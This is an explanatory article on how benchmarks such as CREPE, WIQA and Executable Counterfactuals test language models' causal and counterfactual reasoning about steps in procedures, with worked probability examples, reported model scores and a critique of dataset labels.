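# Testing whether language models can reason causally about hypothetical events in procedures

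## Procedures, entity states and hypothetical events

A procedure is a goal and an ordered list of steps that lead to it, such as a recipe or a repair guide. Researchers also count natural processes like erosion and photosynthesis, treating the outcome as the goal. Steps change the things they act on, and those changes make other events more or less likely, including events the text doesn't mention. After a cook heats the pan, for example, touching it would burn a hand, and anyone following the recipe knows this even without a warning.

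A language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict words from the words around them. Since 2019, researchers have built tests of whether such models can make inferences like the one about the pan. In a typical test, the model receives a procedure and a hypothetical event, one that the procedure does not mention, and has to judge how the steps affect the event's likelihood. The difficult part is inferring the unstated link between a step and the event. "Heat the pan" can lead to a burnt hand only because it makes the pan hot, and the reader has to infer this because the recipe does not say it.

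### Washing sneakers

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) use an example to explain CREPE, their benchmark of hand-written procedures, in *Causal Reasoning About Entities and Events in Procedural Texts*. The goal is to wash sneakers, and the steps are to remove the shoelaces and then rinse. The hypothetical event is "my feet get wet by wearing the sneakers", although nobody in the procedure puts the sneakers on.

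To judge whether feet will get wet, a reader has to identify which property of the sneakers matters. Sneakers vary in colour, size, cleanliness and wetness, but of these only wetness affects the outcome. The goal of washing them is a distraction because it concerns cleanliness.

The reader then infers how wet the sneakers are after each step. They presumably start dry, though this is not in the text. Removing the laces doesn't change how wet they are, but rinsing does. That step is only the word "rinse", with no object and no mention of water, so the reader must also assume that it applies to the sneakers and not to the laces just removed. Finally, the reader needs the everyday knowledge that wet shoes make the feet inside them wet.

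| Step | State of the sneakers | Wet feet from wearing them | Likelihood change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | dry | unlikely | – |
| Remove the shoelaces | dry | unlikely | equally likely |
| Rinse | wet | likely | more likely |

The model's task is to fill in the right-hand column. For step i, Zhang and colleagues define the likelihood change of an event e as

δᵢ = p(e | s₁, …, sᵢ, G) − p(e | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, G)

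where G is the goal, s₁ to sᵢ are the steps so far, and p(e | …) is the probability of the event given whatever stands after the bar. A positive δ means "more likely", a negative one "less likely", and zero "equally likely". Nobody has to put a number on either probability, because the sign of the difference settles the label.

The change in likelihood is easy to confuse with the likelihood itself. If the next step were to scrub the sneakers, wet feet would still be very likely, but the correct label would be "equally likely" because the sneakers were already wet. Leaving the sneakers on a warm radiator overnight would make the event "less likely".

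### Entities, attributes and states

An event is something that happens, such as a burn or a sizzling sound. An entity is a thing that the steps act on or that the event involves. An attribute is one of the entity's properties, and an entity state is the value of that attribute at a given step. In the step "heat the pan", the entity is the pan, the attribute is its temperature, and the state changes from cool to hot.

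*FABLE* (Pallagani, Aydin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on how things flow from one step to the next, formally defines a procedure as a triple (G, S, ≤), consisting of a goal, a set of steps and an order on the steps. The order may be partial. For example, a cook can chop the vegetables before or after heating the oil, but has to do both before frying.

Entity states belong between the steps and the event because, as Dalvi Mishra, Tandon and colleagues (2019) note in *Everything Happens for a Reason*, an action does not depend directly on earlier actions but on the state of the world they left behind. A rinse, a puddle and a rainstorm all leave sneakers wet, and the effect on the wearer's feet is the same. The same action can also have different effects in different states. For example, water hisses when added to hot oil but does little in cold oil. CREPE rests on a stronger version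 of this idea, that every change in the likelihood of a hypothetical event comes from a change in an attribute of some entity.

The link from state to event draws on commonsense causality (Cui, Jin and colleagues, 2024), our intuitive grasp of how one thing helps to bring about another. Such knowledge is rarely complete. *The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality* gives the example that rain makes roads slippery, which is generally true but leaves out the kind of road and how hard it rains. Similarly, wet sneakers make feet wet, but thick socks might keep the feet dry for a minute or two. A test that covers only the direction of change can tolerate many such omissions, since rinsing the sneakers raises the risk of wet feet whatever socks the person wears.

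### Hops, and why fixed facts are different

A hop is one step in a chain of inference. The sneakers example is a multi-hop problem because it takes two hops, from the rinse to the wet sneakers and from the wet sneakers to the wet feet.

Researchers count hops in different ways. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, call the notion "somewhat abstract" and say it covers a wide variety of tasks. The best-known tasks concern documents. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, collected 113,000 questions that require a system to find and combine facts from several Wikipedia texts. For questions of this type, *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) defines a hop as a step that extracts evidence from one further document. Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2019), in *WIQA*, a dataset of what-if questions about natural processes, instead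 count the arrows between a cause and its effect. For example, a cloudy day reduces sunshine (one hop), which reduces photosynthesis (two hops).

Zhang and colleagues contrast their task with a question such as how old the previous US president is. The wording of that question shows how to answer it, by identifying the previous president and then looking up that person's age. Some question sets do leave the system to work out how to find the answer, but the facts it needs don't change along the way. In the sneakers case, the wording doesn't hint that wetness matters, and the answer depends on which steps have already happened, so removing the rinse changes the correct answer.

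One prompting method that Zhang and colleagues tried normally has a model pose follow-up questions and send them to a search engine. A search engine can't determine whether the sneakers in a given procedure are wet at a given step, so they had the model answer its own questions.

### How a model takes the test

A prompt is the text that a model receives. A prompt with examples includes a few solved cases before the new one, so the model can pick up the task without further training. Zhang and colleagues included three solved cases. Fine-tuning changes the model's internal settings by training it further on examples of the task. Tandon and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, on nearly 30,000 of their what-if questions.

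A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. One of Zhang and colleagues' demonstrations states both hops for the sneakers, first that they must be wet for the feet to get wet and then that they are wet, before giving the answer "more likely". A model may write such sentences without relying on them.

### Assistants and robots in the home

Zhang and colleagues had household assistants and robots in mind as applications for this ability. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Proactive AI Assistance with Hierarchical Procedural Understanding*, train models to coach a person through cooking, assembly or repair from live video. Such an assistant has to know what the person has finished and what remains before it can give the next instruction, and should otherwise stay quiet.

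Whether an ordinary action by a robot is dangerous can depend on the state of an object. Wiping a stove burner, for example, is safe when the burner is cold but not when it is hot. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) includes 1,000 test cases in which properties such as temperature, material or cleanliness determine whether an action is safe, and 243 household tasks in scenes with about twelve hazards each. It tested nine models, none newer than late 2025. Qwen3-32B was best at judging single actions, with 92.6% correct, but fewer than 65% of its plans for whole tasks were both successful and safe. Gemini 3 Pro did best on plans, at 78%. The models had a full written description of every object's properties at the start, so the difficulty was in keeping track of consequences over a long series of actions. Models can also recognise a danger and still fail to avoid it. *Look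 Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that ten of twelve models rated more than 87% of hazardous instructions as risky when asked, but only two refused in more than 70% of trials when they controlled the robot.

In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a case similar to the sneakers. A robot wipes up spilled paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing the cloth. Later, its owner asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so its appearance doesn't show whether it still holds paint, and wiping the chair may leave paint on it. Tsai and colleagues argue that the robot should check the cloth rather than rely on a record that it was "cleaned". Written tests are easier than a real kitchen in this respect, because a model that reads "rinse" can assume that the rinsing happened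 and that it worked.

### Two lines of earlier work

The tests bring together two separate research traditions. In one, researchers track how the state of things changes through a text. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues trace this work to the 1970s, when AI researchers wrote programs that read texts with the help of "scripts", structured descriptions of typical sequences of events. Some could explain why an action occurred, but only for a few toy examples and with background knowledge that the researchers had coded by hand. Later statistical methods extracted sequences of events far more effectively, but they mostly captured what happened and in what order. From about 2017, neural networks learned the effects of actions from annotated texts and could follow entities through a whole paragraph.

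Such a system outputs a grid with a row for each step and a column for each entity. In ProPara, a 2018 dataset of 488 science paragraphs, each cell records whether the entity moved, was created, was destroyed or stayed the same. For photosynthesis, the water moves when the roots absorb it and again when it flows to the leaf, and a mixture is created when water, light and carbon dioxide combine there. Recipes fit a grid less neatly because, as *Effective Use of Transformer Networks for Entity Tracking* (2019) notes, ingredients mix and then go by new names, as flour and eggs do once they are batter. *A Dataset for Tracking Entities in Open Domain Procedural Text* (2020) introduced OpenPI, which extended the task to everyday how-to guides and allowed any attribute to be tracked, such as wetness as well as location.

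Work in this tradition treats the entity state as the final answer. *The Role of Semantic Parsing in Understanding Procedural Text* (2023) still defined procedural reasoning as the ability to track entities through a sequence of actions, which leaves out hypothetical events. More recent work examines what happens inside the models. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that language models gather the relevant information at the end, once the question is clear, rather than updating states step by step.

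The other tradition starts from a change and predicts its effects. It grew out of qualitative physics, a branch of AI that reasons about the physical world without exact numbers. In a 1979 thesis, Johan de Kleer followed a disturbance through a device by recording only the sign of each quantity's change. In the retrospective *Qualitative process theory*, Kenneth Forbus (1993) recalled applying this method to steamship propulsion plants for a training system and mostly failing after one early success with a valve. Signs alone carried too little information. They could show that water in a kettle on a lit stove heats up, but not that it will boil, because that depends on how the temperature compares with a threshold. The method could also get causation wrong. From a constraint relating heat, temperature and mass, it could conclude that adding heat reduces the mass.

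*Qualitative Process Theory* (Forbus, 1984) organises reasoning around physical processes such as flowing and boiling, which start and stop when the order of two quantities changes. Its rules are deliberately loose. Under one rule, the level of water in a cup rises with the amount of water. Any increasing function satisfies this rule, so the exact formula isn't needed. The paper's opening what-if questions could appear in a current test. For example, if someone turns on the heat under a container of water, the water might boil, and if the container is sealed, it might blow up.

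Forbus also took up the frame problem, the difficulty of telling which facts change when something happens and which do not. The obvious remedy, writing a rule for every combination of action and property, soon requires too many rules to manage. In the sneakers example, the frame problem arises with the label "equally likely", because a reader has to see that removing the laces changes the shoes but not how wet they are.

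Before a program could use Forbus's theory, someone had to describe the pipes and containers in a formal language. The theory also treated human actions as external. It could trace the effects of closing a valve but could not predict that anyone would close it, whereas a recipe consists almost entirely of such actions. With WIQA, Tandon and colleagues moved the prediction of effects into ordinary language. They noted that earlier datasets on procedures had all tracked states, while theirs asked how states might change if something disturbed the process. In CREPE, Zhang and colleagues then made the entity state an explicit step in the reasoning, so the wet sneakers are an intermediate step towards the answer, which is the wet feet.

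## Deciding what kind of what-if question to ask

One what-if question about the sneakers is whether rinsing them makes wet feet more likely. The owner might also find them still dirty after the wash and ask whether a longer rinse would have cleaned them. The second question is harder because the remaining dirt is evidence about something the instructions leave out, such as whether the stain was mud or paint. Researchers have called both kinds of question "counterfactual", but a model can do well on one and badly on the other, so that label alone doesn't show what a test measures.

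### Pearl's three levels

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Applied to bread dough, they look like this:

| Level | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y \| x) | This dough has stood for two hours. How likely is it to have risen? |
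| Intervention | P(y \| do(x)) | If I leave dough for two hours, will it rise? |
| Counterfactual | P(yₓ \| x′, y′) | I gave this dough one hour and it did not rise. Would it have risen in two? |

P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among the cases where we observe x. The notation do(x) means that somebody sets X to x, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. In the last row, yₓ is the outcome that would occur if X were x, while x′ and y′ are what actually happened.

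Information from one level isn't, in general, enough to answer questions from a higher one. Pearl gives the example of a shop that wants to know what doubling a price would do. Past sales can't show this, because earlier price rises may have happened in different circumstances. A controlled experiment could, but even experiments can't answer some questions about individual cases. For example, doctors who have given patients a drug can't go back and see how the same patients would have fared without it.

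### A worked example with yeast

The answers can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose yeast is live with probability .95, and live yeast raises dough within one hour with probability .98. If live yeast hasn't raised the dough by then, it does so during the second hour with probability .5. Dead yeast never raises dough.

"Will dough left for two hours rise?" is an interventional question. Live yeast succeeds within two hours with probability .98 + ½ × .02 = .99, so the answer is

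.95 × .99 ≈ .94

Now suppose a particular dough did not rise in one hour, and the baker threw it away. Would it have risen in two hours? Answering takes three steps.

1. Abduction, which means inferring the hidden conditions from what happened. Live yeast fails in the first hour with probability .95 × .02 = .019, and dead yeast accounts for another .05, which makes .069 in all. The probability that the yeast was live, given the failure, is therefore .019 / .069 ≈ .275.
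2. Intervention. Change one hour to two and leave everything else about this dough as it was.
3. Prediction. Half of the slow but live doughs rise in the second hour and none of the dead ones do, so the answer is .275 × ½ ≈ .14.

In an imagined batch of 10,000 doughs, 690 have not risen after an hour, 500 of them because the yeast is dead. Only 95 of the 690, about .14, would rise with more time. Dead yeast is much more common among the failed doughs than among all doughs, and a reader who skips abduction misses this and answers .94.

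Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models*, write the three steps as one formula:

P(Y | do(x), x′, y′) = Σᵤ P(Y | do(x), u) P(u | x′, y′)

Here u stands for the hidden conditions. The last factor comes from abduction, and the sum averages the predictions over every condition that might have held.

In the dough example, u has to include more than whether the yeast was alive. Someone who correctly infers a .275 chance of live yeast, but then applies the general success rate of .99, gets .27. That is the right answer for a fresh dough made with the same yeast, but the original dough was already known to be slow. *What is a counterfactual*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the point with a game of chance, where working out what would have happened requires knowing whether the other version of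 the game uses the same die roll or a new one.

Seeing that a step happened and making it happen can also give different probabilities for the outcome. Imagine a bakery where the staff check each dough after an hour, bake those that have risen and leave the rest for another hour. A visitor who looks at the doughs that have stood for two hours finds that only 14% have risen. If the staff left every dough for two hours, 94% would rise.

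The answer of .14 assumes that dough which has risen after one hour is still risen after two. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Pearl, 2013) shows that probabilities alone can set bounds on the answer to a counterfactual question, but finding the exact answer also requires some knowledge of the mechanism. Suppose a baker knew only that 93.1% of one set of doughs had risen after an hour and 94.05% of another set after two. If dough could collapse when left too long, those figures would be compatible with any answer from .14 to 1. For the answer to be 1, every dough that hadn't risen after an hour would have to rise with more time, and some that had risen would have to collapse.

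### Where CREPE and WIQA belong

CREPE's questions are about how a step changes the likelihood of an event, while WIQA's are about the effects of a change to a natural process, such as whether less wind would lead to more erosion by the ocean. Zhang and colleagues say that predicting the likelihood of hypothetical events is "also known as counterfactual reasoning", and Tandon and colleagues present WIQA as a resource for research on counterfactual reasoning.

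Both tests are interventional, because the reader reasons forwards from a step or a change to its effects. Neither requires abduction, because the item includes no outcome of a particular wash to reason back from. The reader has to fill in facts that the text omits, such as the sneakers being dry at the start, but does so from general knowledge.

CREPE's labels depend on reading each step as an action. Zhang and colleagues define the likelihood change with ordinary conditional probabilities, and under that definition a step can also count as evidence. For example, the step "open the window to let the smoke out" is evidence of smoke, which makes the event "the smoke alarm goes off" more likely, but the act of opening the window makes it less likely. Without a rule for choosing between these readings, two careful annotators could give opposite labels and both be right. CREPE's annotators had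 to name the change in an entity behind each change in likelihood. The obvious change here is that the smoke thins, which gives the label "less likely".

### The dispute over the word "counterfactual"

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, object to calling tests of this kind counterfactual. They argue that if an item states everything relevant, a model can change the input as instructed and solve the result as a new problem, without having to look back at what happened. One of their examples is a well-known test in which models add numbers in an unfamiliar base. 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9. Switching the base is an intervention, but the model has no hidden fact to infer. They worry that success on such items leads people to credit models with an untested ability. They don't discuss CREPE, and they mention WIQA only in passing, but the objection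 applies to both.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) takes the same strict view about systems that simulate possible futures, arguing that without abduction, a supposed counterfactual is "only conditional generation with causal language attached". If two simulated futures differ in hidden background factors as well as in the action taken, comparing them doesn't isolate the action's effect.

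There is a reasonable case for the looser use, however. In everyday English and in much of philosophy, a counterfactual is a conditional whose first half is contrary to fact, so "if the wind weren't blowing" qualifies when the paragraph describes wind. Pearl's hierarchy leaves room for this use because its counterfactual level includes the interventional one. He notes that "What will happen if we double the price?" can be rephrased as "What would happen had the price been twice its current value?" Vashishtha and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers they criticise were studying robustness or bias and never meant the word in its causal sense. The looser use is also still current. *METER* (2026), a benchmark of 4,145 passages built explicitly on Pearl's levels, defines its counterfactual level as inference under hypothetical conditions that differ from the context, and *Better Think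 Thrice* (2026) uses the word for questions with a changed premise.

The objection is right about what the scores mean, whatever one thinks of the vocabulary. Even a model with a perfect score on CREPE might be unable to infer from flat dough that the yeast was dead.

The same problem can affect tests with a formal causal basis. Gendron and colleagues quote an item from CLadder, a set of questions about small causal systems, in which either drinking coffee or an "unobserved" factor leads to a high salary. The item then says that this factor is inactive, so the model doesn't have to infer its value. Most of the models they tested did little better than guessing, even when given the correct causal graph, and they concluded that the models' weakness was in prediction. That may well be true of these items, but a test that states the hidden value is unlikely to reveal a weakness in abduction.

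### Programs with a hidden variable

Vashishtha and colleagues built their own test from short Python programs with a visible input x and a hidden input r. The model sees the program and the result of one run, and has to work out what the output could have been if x had been different and r had stayed the same. A paired version of each question reveals r and changes nothing else, so the model doesn't need abduction to infer r from the result.

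A small program in the same style (not one of theirs) shows how this works:

```
def f(x, r):         # r is a whole number from 2 to 8
    if r < 5:
        y = x + r
    else:
        y = x * r
    return y % 5     # remainder after dividing by 5
```

Suppose x = 16 returned 3. Of the possible values of r, only 2 and 8 fit, since 16 + 2 = 18 and 16 × 8 = 128 both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. With x = 17, r = 2 returns 4 and r = 8 returns 1, so the complete answer is {1, 4}. If the paired version reveals that r is 8, the answer is just 1.

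Vashishtha and colleagues deliberately included remainders in their training programs because, in real life too, several hidden conditions can explain the same observation. They scored models against the full set of valid answers in two ways. Exact match gives credit only if the model lists every valid answer and no others. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are valid with the share of valid answers that it found. A model that answered only 4 in the example would score zero on exact match and two thirds on F1.

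They tested four types of program: simple if-else branches, longer nested branches, programs with three hidden inputs, and while loops, which repeat an operation until some condition fails. They also wrote word problems. In one, Ravi orders six catering trays at $68 each with a 14% discount, plus an unstated service fee per tray, and pays $353.88. The task is to work out what eleven trays would have cost. The six discounted trays come to $350.88, so the remaining $3 is the fee, at 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays would then have cost $643.28 plus $5.50 in fees, or $648.78. In the paired version of the problem, the fee is stated.

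Accuracy fell by 25 to 40 percent from the revealed to the hidden versions for strong models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. The word problems had a gap too. GPT-4o solved 93.1% of them with the fee revealed and 68.6% with it hidden, and Llama 3.3 70B went from 95.1% to 82.2%. Exact-match scores on the hidden versions of the programs varied a good deal by type:

| Model | If-else | Longer if-else | Three hidden inputs | While loops |
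|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 4.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |

The pairing is the best feature of this design, because it shows that models could mostly run the programs when they had all the inputs. But the drop in scores when r is hidden doesn't measure abduction alone, because hiding r also adds calculation and can turn a question with one answer into one with several, all of which the model must list. On the simple if-else programs, o4-mini scored 91.1 on F1 but 76.2 on exact match, so many of its errors there were sets with missing or extra answers.

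The two rows of trained models in the table show the results of Vashishtha and colleagues' attempt to teach the skill to small Qwen models. They fine-tuned one group on worked solutions written by a stronger model. They trained the other with reinforcement learning, in which the models produced their own solutions and received a reward when the final set of answers was exactly right. Both groups trained only on simple if-else programs. Fine-tuning worked well on similar programs and helped a little with three hidden inputs, but it made the 7B model slightly worse on while loops and did not carry over to the word problems. Reinforcement learning improved results on every type of program and on the word problems, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than a pattern for if-else code. However, the 7B model still solved only about 8% of the while-loop items.

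The researchers had o4-mini grade the models' written reasoning for planning (whether a solution worked back to r and then forward to the new output) and for execution (whether the arithmetic was right). Larger Qwen models executed better but did not plan better. The models trained by reinforcement learning planned best, and most of their remaining errors on the harder programs were calculation errors. Some solutions assumed an arbitrary value for r, which is a failure of abduction. The grading also penalised solutions that tried every possible r in turn. That seems harsh, because when r has only seven possible values, trying them all and keeping those that fit is a valid but slow way to do abduction.

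A separate experiment supports the view that models can learn this. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of numbers generated by the rule y = βx + u, where u is random noise. To predict what y would have been for a different x, the network has to recover u from the original pair, a step called abduction, and then reuse it. A 12-layer network came close to the lowest possible error. A transformer without attention, the component that lets it copy information from earlier in its input, did not learn the task, but three older types of network that have no attention did. A linear rule with one unknown is much simpler than a recipe, but the result shows that the transformer architecture does not rule out abduction.

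### Results on newer models

o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet date from the spring of 2025, and newer models have since taken other tests of counterfactual reasoning. *CausalT5k* (2026) reports 59.5% correct for GPT-5.2 and 56.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a selection of counterfactual items, against 71.5% for the much older GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-5.2 often lost marks by answering "it depends" when the scenario did settle the matter, which happened on 15% of items. GPT-3.5 seldom hedged, but on 27.5% of items it invented causes that the scenario did not contain. A low score can therefore reflect caution as well as poor inference, and the older model's lead is weak evidence that it reasons better.

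*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 51.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 49.3% on 1,200 questions from a test called CounterBench Alpha, where guessing gives 50%. Letting them reason first made no clear difference. A random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, scored 79.1%. It probably picked up answer-predicting patterns left by the way the questions were generated, rather than understanding causation better than GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, neither high nor low scores on this test are strong evidence about counterfactual reasoning. Open-ended questions avoid fixed answer labels but are much harder to grade. The best of six models scored 64.62% on the open-ended questions in *The Illusion of What If* (2026).

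### Choosing a level and hiding a condition

The right level depends on what the model will have to do. Interventional questions suit a kitchen assistant that warns people before they touch a hot pan, and the CREPE format covers them well. An assistant that helps when something has gone wrong needs abduction. Questions about the future can require it too. "My dough hasn't risen after an hour, should I give it another?" depends on the same inference about the yeast as the question about the discarded dough, and has the same answer of .14. An item's level depends on whether it reports an outcome that carries information about a hidden condition, so the tense of the question is an unreliable guide.

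To add a hidden condition to a procedure item, the writer picks an unstated fact that the steps depend on, such as the yeast being alive, the battery being charged or the socket working. The writer then includes an outcome that reveals this fact and asks what would have happened if something else about the same case had been different.

Whether an example works also depends on the answer format. The yeast example works as a yes-or-no question because .94 and .14 fall on opposite sides of .5. It would fail with CREPE's three labels, because a second hour makes risen dough more likely both in general and for the dough that failed to rise. A model that ignored the failure would still choose the correct label. With those labels, the hidden condition has to block the effect completely.

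In a cleaner example, the procedure is to fill a kettle, switch it on, wait three minutes and pour. The question is how waiting ten minutes instead would have changed how likely someone was to get scalded by touching the water.

| What the item adds | Correct label |
|---|---|
| Nothing | more likely |
| After three minutes the water was still completely cold. | equally likely |
| After three minutes the water was still completely cold. The kettle was unplugged. | equally likely |
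| After three minutes the water was lukewarm. | more likely |

A model that answers correctly when told about the plug, but not when told only that the water is cold, is failing at abduction. Without the lukewarm version, a model could learn to answer "equally likely" whenever an item mentions an observation. The wording should also make clear that the question is about the same kettle on the same occasion, or a model could reasonably assume that somebody would plug it in next time.

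Vashishtha and colleagues used a further check that can also be applied to procedures. They varied the hidden value in each word problem and replaced the problem if the answer stayed the same. For the kettle, the writer would compare the answers with the power on and off. A question about whether waiting ten minutes would have made the kettle heavier would fail this check, because the answer is the same either way and the cold water doesn't help the reader answer it.

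## Writing test items by hand and scoring them

Zhang and colleagues wrote the test items in CREPE by hand, in three phases. They first wrote a procedure or took one from the web. They then thought of hypothetical events whose likelihood would change during the procedure, and labelled every step for each event. Finally, they explained the changes in likelihood by recording an entity, one of its attributes, and how that attribute changed. Following their guidelines, they favoured varied topics, events whose likelihood changes more than once, and changes that depend on something the steps don't state.

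The benchmark has 183 procedures with 1,219 steps, or six to seven short steps each. Household tasks (52) and recipes (43) make up about half. The rest cover technology (24), crafts (21), sports (15), travel (8) and other topics (20).

### A complete item

The documentation on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, illustrates the format with a procedure for cleaning a kitchen counter. The event is "My skin makes contact with things I touch", and the entity state that affects it is that the hands are covered.

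| Step | Skin touches things | Hands are covered |
|---|---|---|
| Wear rubber gloves. | less likely | more likely |
| Get towels and wipes. | equally likely | equally likely |
| Use wipes to wipe kitchen counter. | equally likely | equally likely |
| Use towels to clean kitchen counter. | equally likely | equally likely |
| Store the gloves. | more likely | less likely |

The last step leaves unsaid that the gloves came off. The reader has to infer it, because nobody can store gloves while wearing them.

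In the documentation, the right-hand column of this example is reversed, so putting on gloves makes covered hands less likely. The only mistake is that someone swapped step numbers 1 and 5. The labels are correct in the data file, Hugging Face's *crepe test*.

### From the state to the event

As with the sneakers, the labels record only the sign of δᵢ(e), the change that step i makes to the likelihood of event e. For the first step, the change is measured from the likelihood before the procedure starts. Adding up the changes would give the total change in likelihood over the procedure, but the signs alone can't give that total. In the glove item, the labels show that skin contact became less likely and later more likely again, but not whether storing the gloves undid the whole effect of wearing them.

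Each label in CREPE concerns one step, which fits Pallagani and colleagues' description of CREPE as focused on "single-step causal effects", but the right label often depends on earlier steps. For example, storing the gloves exposes the hands only because someone put the gloves on four steps earlier.

Zhang and colleagues write their hypothesis, that entity states account for every change in an event's likelihood, as an equation in which the two changes are equal. That can't be quite right, because in the glove item they have opposite signs. A looser version follows from elementary probability. Let a be the state "hands are covered", and suppose the steps affect the event only through a. Then

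δᵢ(e) = [p(e | a) − p(e | not a)] × δᵢ(a)

The last factor is the first hop, from the step to the state, and the bracket is the second hop, from the state to the event. Suppose the probability of skin contact is .05 when the hands are covered and .95 when they are bare. The bracket is then −.9. If wearing gloves raises the probability of covered hands from 0 to 1, the probability of skin contact falls by .9.

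The bracket stays the same throughout the procedure, so if one state explains an event, the state's labels should either match the event's labels at every step or reverse them at every step. In the development file on Hugging Face, they do so for about four fifths of the events that have an annotated state. Someone who sees those annotations therefore knows where nearly all the changes are and only has to work out their direction, which matters for any experiment that gives the states to a model.

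### What one state per event leaves out

Zhang and colleagues call the rule of one state per change an over-simplification that makes evaluation easier. The rule causes a problem in their own longer version of the sneakers procedure. One event there is "I put on the sneakers and go outside", and the annotated state is whether the laces are on the shoes. The event becomes less likely when the laces come off and more likely when they go back on. The fourth step, rubbing in detergent, is labelled "equally likely", although most people would be less inclined to go out in damp shoes. The labels for another event in the same procedure show that the sneakers are damp after this step. A model that considers both the laces and the damp is therefore marked wrong on this item.

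Sometimes the annotated state doesn't explain the event. In a procedure for making tea, the annotated state for the event "The water has a taste of tea" is that the water is boiling. The taste appears when the boiling water meets the tea bag in the mug, but the annotation marks the water as no longer boiling at that same point. Eight of the benchmark's 324 events have no annotated state.

The writers also had to choose events that depend clearly on one entity. Zhang and colleagues also wanted events that people carrying out the procedure would care about, and acknowledge that these aims conflict. "The guests enjoy the meal" matters to a cook but depends on too many things. "The soil is wet" is easy to label, but its recorded state is that somebody has watered the soil. The event almost restates that state, so the second hop, from state to event, disappears. A model could do well on such items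 with entity tracking alone.

Wording can also make an item ambiguous. "My feet get wet by wearing the sneakers" can mean that the wearer's feet would get wet, or that somebody will wear the sneakers and get wet feet. Suppose that before the rinse, the chance of somebody wearing them is .3, and the chance of wet feet from wearing them is .01. After the rinse, the chance of wet feet from wearing them is .95, but few people wear dripping shoes, so the chance of somebody wearing them is .002. The probability of both falls from .003 to .0019, so the literal answer is "less likely", although the intended answer is "more likely". Some CREPE items avoid this problem by using "if", as in "The tent gets wet inside if it rains", and anyone writing new items could do this throughout.

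### Who wrote which half

Six of the authors wrote the development set of 42 procedures and checked one another's work. Students in an artificial intelligence class at the University of Pennsylvania wrote the test set of 141 procedures for extra credit. The authors then corrected or discarded faulty items.

Zhang and colleagues divided the work like this because the same few people tend to think of similar events and put the changes in similar places. They used the development set to design their prompts, so the prompts could have come to suit their own habits without anyone noticing. Testing the prompts on other people's items gives only partial protection, since the students followed the authors' guidelines and the authors edited the results. The two sets also differ in ways that nobody has identified. One GPT-3 model scored .350 on the development set and .533 on the test set, a result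 that Zhang and colleagues confirmed but could not explain.

CREPE has no training set because a model could learn the annotators' habits from thousands of examples and score well without making the inference. As a result, researchers can't use CREPE to find out how much fine-tuning on the task would improve a model. Newer models may still have trained on the answers, which have been on the web since 2023.

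Both sets contain slips:

| Step | Event | Published label |
|---|---|---|
| Dry your dog. | Hugging the dog leaves water on my clothes. | more likely |
| Close the lid (of an oil diffuser). | I can add oil to the diffuser. | more likely |
| Stretch to warm up (before a run). | The risk of getting injured is reduced. | less likely |

The stretching label would be right for "I get injured", so the writer probably overlooked the word "reduced". Some entity-state labels are wrong too. In a procedure for painting a house, waiting three hours for the paint to dry is labeled as making dry walls "less likely".

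A few items contradict each other. A procedure for taking a shower appears with the event "I get on new and clean clothes" and again with "I get on new/clean clothes". In one version, stepping into the shower makes the event less likely and drying off has no effect, while in the other, stepping in has no effect and drying off makes it more likely. A model that gives the same answers to both versions will be marked wrong on some of them.

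These cases are a small share of the labels, but because of them a perfect reasoner would score less than 1. Most are in the two smaller classes, where each label has more effect on the score.

### How many changes there are

The number of steps understates the number of judgements, because each event has its own label at every step. The published files have 727 labels in the development set and 1,520 in the test set:

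| | Events | Equally likely | More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development set | 101 | 583 | 86 | 58 |
| Test set | 223 | 1,176 | 230 | 114 |

The paper reports 324 changes in likelihood, 144 in the development set and 180 in the test set. The development file does contain 144, but the test file contains 344. The figure of 180 looks like a mistake. The two files together contain exactly 324 events, so someone may have taken the number of events for the total number of changes and subtracted 144 to get 180. The paper's baseline scores also imply around 300 changes in the test set. Some labels may have changed since the paper, though, because the change log of Hugging Face's *CREPE* includes a fix to both files.

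By design, the likelihood of every event in CREPE changes at least once during the procedure. The dataset therefore has no events that the procedure doesn't affect, such as rain while somebody washes sneakers. Such items would be needed to detect a kitchen assistant that warns about everything. The guidelines favoured events with several changes, but 127 of the 223 events in the test set change exactly once.

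### Macro F1, worked out

About four fifths of the labels are "equally likely", so a model that always gives that answer is right about 80% of the time without any causal reasoning. Because this makes accuracy a poor measure, Zhang and colleagues use macro F1, which gives each of the three classes equal weight.

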